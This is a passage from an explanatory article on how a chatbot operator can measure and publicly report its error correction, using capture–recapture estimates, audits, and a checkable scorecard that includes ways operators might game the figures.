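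The tax repair accounts for 93 percent of that benefit. If the engineers had repaired only the other 29 types, the operator could still have claimed to have fixed 24 percent of its known error types, but it would have prevented only 0.6 percent of its wrong answers. *An Upper Bound on the Probability* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) makes the same point about ordinary software, where ten defects behind an obscure menu threaten fewer users than one on the sign-in screen.

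The operator should calculate the benefit of a repair from error rates, not from the number of wrong answers. People stop asking about a tax deadline once it has passed, so the number of wrong answers would fall even without a repair. Suppose 200,000 people a week ask about the deadline, and a repair cuts the error rate on that question from 20 percent to 1 percent. That reduction would be the same if fewer people asked.

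The next general audit probably won't confirm the improvement. The repairs should lower the overall error rate from 5 percent to about 4.6 percent, but the difference between two audits of 4,000 answers each has a margin of error of about 0.9 percentage points. Testing the largest repairs separately gives a much clearer result.

Weighting by the number of people also ignores severity. A dangerously wrong medicine limit that reaches 400 people would count for a hundredth as much as the wrong tax deadline, so the operator should report severe errors separately.

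### Estimating what nobody has found

An operator can repair only the error types that somebody has found. To estimate how many remain unfound, it can compare the results of two independent searches. Biologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to count animals. They catch some, mark and release them, and see how many marked animals turn up in a second catch.

Suppose users report 120 error types, judges find 80 in the audit, and 24 are on both lists. The judges found 24 of the 120 types that users had reported, or 20 percent. If they also found 20 percent of all the types that exist, then their 80 types are a fifth of the total, which must be 400. The general formula is

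*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ ÷ *m* = 120 × 80 ÷ 24 = 400

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers found in each search and *m* is the number found in both. The two searches together found 120 + 80 − 24 = 176 types, so about 224 remain unfound.

For small samples, statisticians prefer Chapman's version, which adds 1 to each of the three counts and subtracts 1 from the result. It gives 391 here, with a 95 percent range from about 280 to 500. Even if all the assumptions hold, the number of unfound types could therefore be from about 100 to 330.

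*Estimating the number of homeless deaths in France, 2008–2010*, which applies the method to two lists of deaths, sets out four assumptions. For a chatbot they are:

1. Finding an error type in one search doesn't change the chance of finding it in the other. Judges who have read the user reports would break this rule.
2. Staff can tell when both searches have found the same type. If they overlook 4 of the 24 matches, the estimate rises to 480.
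3. All error types are equally easy to find.
4. No types appear or disappear between the searches, as they might if the operator changed the model halfway through.

The reported errors must also be real. If 30 of the users' 120 types were mistaken complaints, the correct calculation would be 90 × 80 ÷ 24, or 300.

Error types are never equally easy to find. Users and judges both tend to catch the obvious ones, such as a wrong date for a famous event, and miss the subtle ones, such as a mistake in a tax rule. Their lists then overlap too much, and the estimate comes out too low. In this example, the chatbot has 1,000 error types, 100 obvious and 900 subtle.

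| Error types | Found by users | Found by judges | Found by both | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 60 | 35 | 21 | 100 |
| Subtle | 60 | 45 | 3 | 900 |
| All together | 120 | 80 | 24 | 400 |

The totals are the same as before, but 824 types remain unfound instead of 224. Estimating the two groups separately gives the right answer if staff can sort the types by difficulty. But with only three matches among the subtle types, one more or one fewer would change the estimate by hundreds.

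The audit results can serve as a warning that some error types are much more common than others. If the chatbot had 400 equally common types, 200 wrong answers drawn at random would include about 157 of them, but the judges found only 80.

The estimate can also be too high if a type found in one search is less likely to turn up in the other, for example because the judges skip subjects that users have already complained about. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends at least three sources, because it's impossible to tell from only two whether they depend on each other. An operator could use a team of testers as the third source.

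### Where software developers have used the method

Software developers have used capture–recapture since 1992, according to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*. Two inspectors separately read the same code or design document, and the overlap between their lists of defects is used to estimate how many both missed. *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El-Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) cites a review which found that inspections catch only 57 percent of defects on average.

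El-Emam and Laitenberger simulated 1,000 inspections in each of 48 situations, varying the skill of the inspectors and the difficulty of the defects. Chapman's version worked best for deciding whether to inspect a document again. That decision can be right even when the estimate is wrong. If inspectors find 20 of 30 defects and the method puts the total at 24, they will think they found 83 percent when they found 67 percent. Both figures are above a company minimum of, for example, 57 percent, so the document would pass either way.

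Tests on real defects have given mixed results. *Evaluation of capture-recapture models* studied requirements documents from a university course. Its estimates were too low after one inspection and too high after two, but still useful for deciding whether to inspect again. *A dynamic capture-recapture model for software defect prediction* (Bucholz and Laplante, 2009) adapted the method to released software by replacing expert inspectors with users' defect reports, which is closer to a chatbot operator's position.

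There are also a few uses in AI. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) mentions one project that estimated how complete an AI security audit was and another that used AI judges to count labelling errors. The second project's estimated ranges were valid but too wide to be more useful than a simple count.

Theodoro's own tests used several incomplete logs of AI agents' actions. When each log lost records at random, the 95 percent range contained the true number of actions about 95 percent of the time. When the logs lost a fifth more of the actions that one record could never show, the range contained the true number only 19 percent of the time. The range was hardly any wider, so an operator can't tell from the estimate alone that something has gone wrong. The operator should treat the 224 unfound types as a rough minimum, since its two searches probably favour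 the same obvious errors.

### How often users will meet an unfound error

The number of undiscovered error types doesn't show how many people they affect. To gauge that, the operator can count the error types that turned up exactly once in the audit. Judges nearly missed these types, so their count gives a rough idea of how much the audit missed.

Suppose 50 of the 200 wrong answers were the only examples of their type. Then about 50 ÷ 200, or 25 percent, of all wrong answers belong to types that the judges didn't find, which is 125,000 answers a week. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas show that this estimate is slightly too high on average, which is safer than too low. The estimate requires a random sample of what users encounter, not user reports, which leave out the errors that people don't notice.

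*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) presents a version that lets testers check the result after every answer and stop when they like. An ordinary margin of error would be misleading if testers stopped as soon as the result looked good. The researchers tried their version on about 5,000 real sessions with AI coding agents, whose failures they sorted into 538 categories.

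The chance that the next session would fail in a new way fell slowly from about 15 percent, and testers needed an average of 3,045 sessions to establish that it was below 10 percent. When an AI judge did most of the marking, they needed only 896 fully reliable labels but had to run 8,943 sessions. Li and colleagues warn that the method ignores how serious a failure is, so an operator could find that new failures are rare and still miss a catastrophic one.

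### How an operator could game the measures

Suppose the operator moves its feedback button into a menu, and confirmed reports fall from 3,000 a week to 1,000. If engineers still repair 900, the repaired share rises from 30 to 90 percent, even though the chatbot is no more accurate and the operator has done no extra work. The audit shows that the error rate is still 5 percent and the reporting rate has dropped from 0.6 to 0.2 percent.

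Facebook's count of complaints in Germany was low for a similar reason. A German law required large social networks to publish how many complaints they received about illegal content. In its first report, in July 2018, Facebook listed 886, compared with 215,000 for YouTube and 265,000 for Twitter, according to the Library of Congress' *Germany* (2019). The other two put the legal complaint form next to each post, while Facebook put it in its Help Center. Most people used the ordinary reporting button instead, and Facebook didn't include those complaints.

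The German regulator called the form "too hidden" and fined Facebook €2 million for an incomplete report. In this case, the comparison with competitors revealed the problem. Hidden forms were still an issue in 2025, when the European Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram did not give users simple ways to report illegal content (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). Meta, which owns both, avoided a fine in November 2026 by promising to make reporting easier within four months (Holt, *Meta avoids a hefty EU fine*, 2026).

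Setting a target for fewer corrections makes it more tempting to game the count, since the easiest way to meet the target is to ignore complaints. Orloff reports that the Orlando Sentinel's editors wanted 5 percent fewer errors in 2004 and judged the result by the number of corrections, which rose by 6.3 percent. The Boston Globe also counted its corrections, but its editor had staff call news sources from time to time to ask whether stories were accurate. Those calls would have shown whether a drop in corrections reflected a drop in errors.

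Each measure needs a partner of this kind.

| Measure | How an operator could improve it without helping users | What would expose this |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | Make the chatbot refuse hard questions, or use lenient judges | Refusal rate; a second marking by outsiders |
| Reporting rate | Ask users to report trivial errors | Reporting rate for misleading and severe errors |
| Acceptance rate | Accept every report, including mistaken ones | Outside review of accepted reports |
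| Repaired share of confirmed reports | Hide the button, or confirm only errors that are easy to repair | Reporting rate; outside review of rejected reports |
| Number of error types repaired | Repair rare types, or split one type into ten | Share of wrong answers prevented |
| Time to repair | Leave difficult reports open, or close them without a repair | Number and age of open reports; recurrence rate |
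| Recurrence rate | Retest only the original wording | Retests with an outsider's wording |
| Share of affected people told | Rate misleading errors as minor, or post notices in old conversations | Outside severity ratings; share of notices opened |

Some of this would be unintentional. A designer may move the feedback button just to tidy the screen. The operator should record changes to the button, the judges' instructions and the severity scale alongside the figures, so that readers can check whether one of them explains a sudden improvement.

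### A scorecard an outsider could check

A scorecard is hard to check if its terms are vague. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) compared two well-known databases of AI failures and found 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident Database and 9,218 in the OECD's monitor. The two define an incident slightly differently, and the OECD's automated filters capture some reports that aren't about a single event. An operator should publish its definitions of a wrong answer, an error type and a repair, and recalculate earlier figures whenever it changes a definition.

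The scorecard below uses the invented week. It adds a refusal rate of 2 percent and assumes that the judges found no severe errors. The outsider could be a university, a consumer group or a complaints body. It needs access to some of the operator's records, with personal details removed, but it can do several of the checks just by using the chatbot.

| Line | Result | How an outsider can check it |
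|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 5% of 10 million (range 4.3–5.7%) | Mark 400 of the 4,000 audited answers again |
| Severe errors | None in 4,000, so probably below 0.08% | Ask risky questions that have known answers |
| Refusals | 2% of questions | Ask a fixed set of questions every month |
| Wrong answers reported | At least 0.6% | Try to report an error, with and without an account |
| Reports accepted | 60% of 5,000 | Review 100 accepted and 100 rejected reports |
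| Confirmed reports repaired in a month | 30% of 3,000, or 0.18% of wrong answers | Report 100 verified errors and ask the same questions a month later |
| Confirmed reports still open | 2,100 | Draw 50 and look up when users sent them |
| Wrong answers prevented | 8.2% a week | Retest the largest repairs and check how often people ask those questions |
| Recurrence of the largest repaired error | 1% (3 of 300) | Ask about the tax deadline in new wordings |
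| People told | 85% of those given the wrong tax deadline, 6.8% of all those given a wrong answer | Ask volunteers who saved the wrong answer whether a notice arrived |
| Error types not yet found | About 224, probably more | Recalculate from the lists of 120 and 80 types |

The second marking of the audit matters most because many other lines depend on it. Suppose the operator's judges marked 20 of the 400 answers as wrong, and outside judges using the same written definition mark 32. If the outside judges are right, the error rate is about 8 percent, and the chatbot gave about 800,000 wrong answers that week. The reporting rate falls from 0.6 to under 0.4 percent and the correction rate from 0.18 to 0.11 percent, but the operator can still say it repaired 30 percent of confirmed reports.
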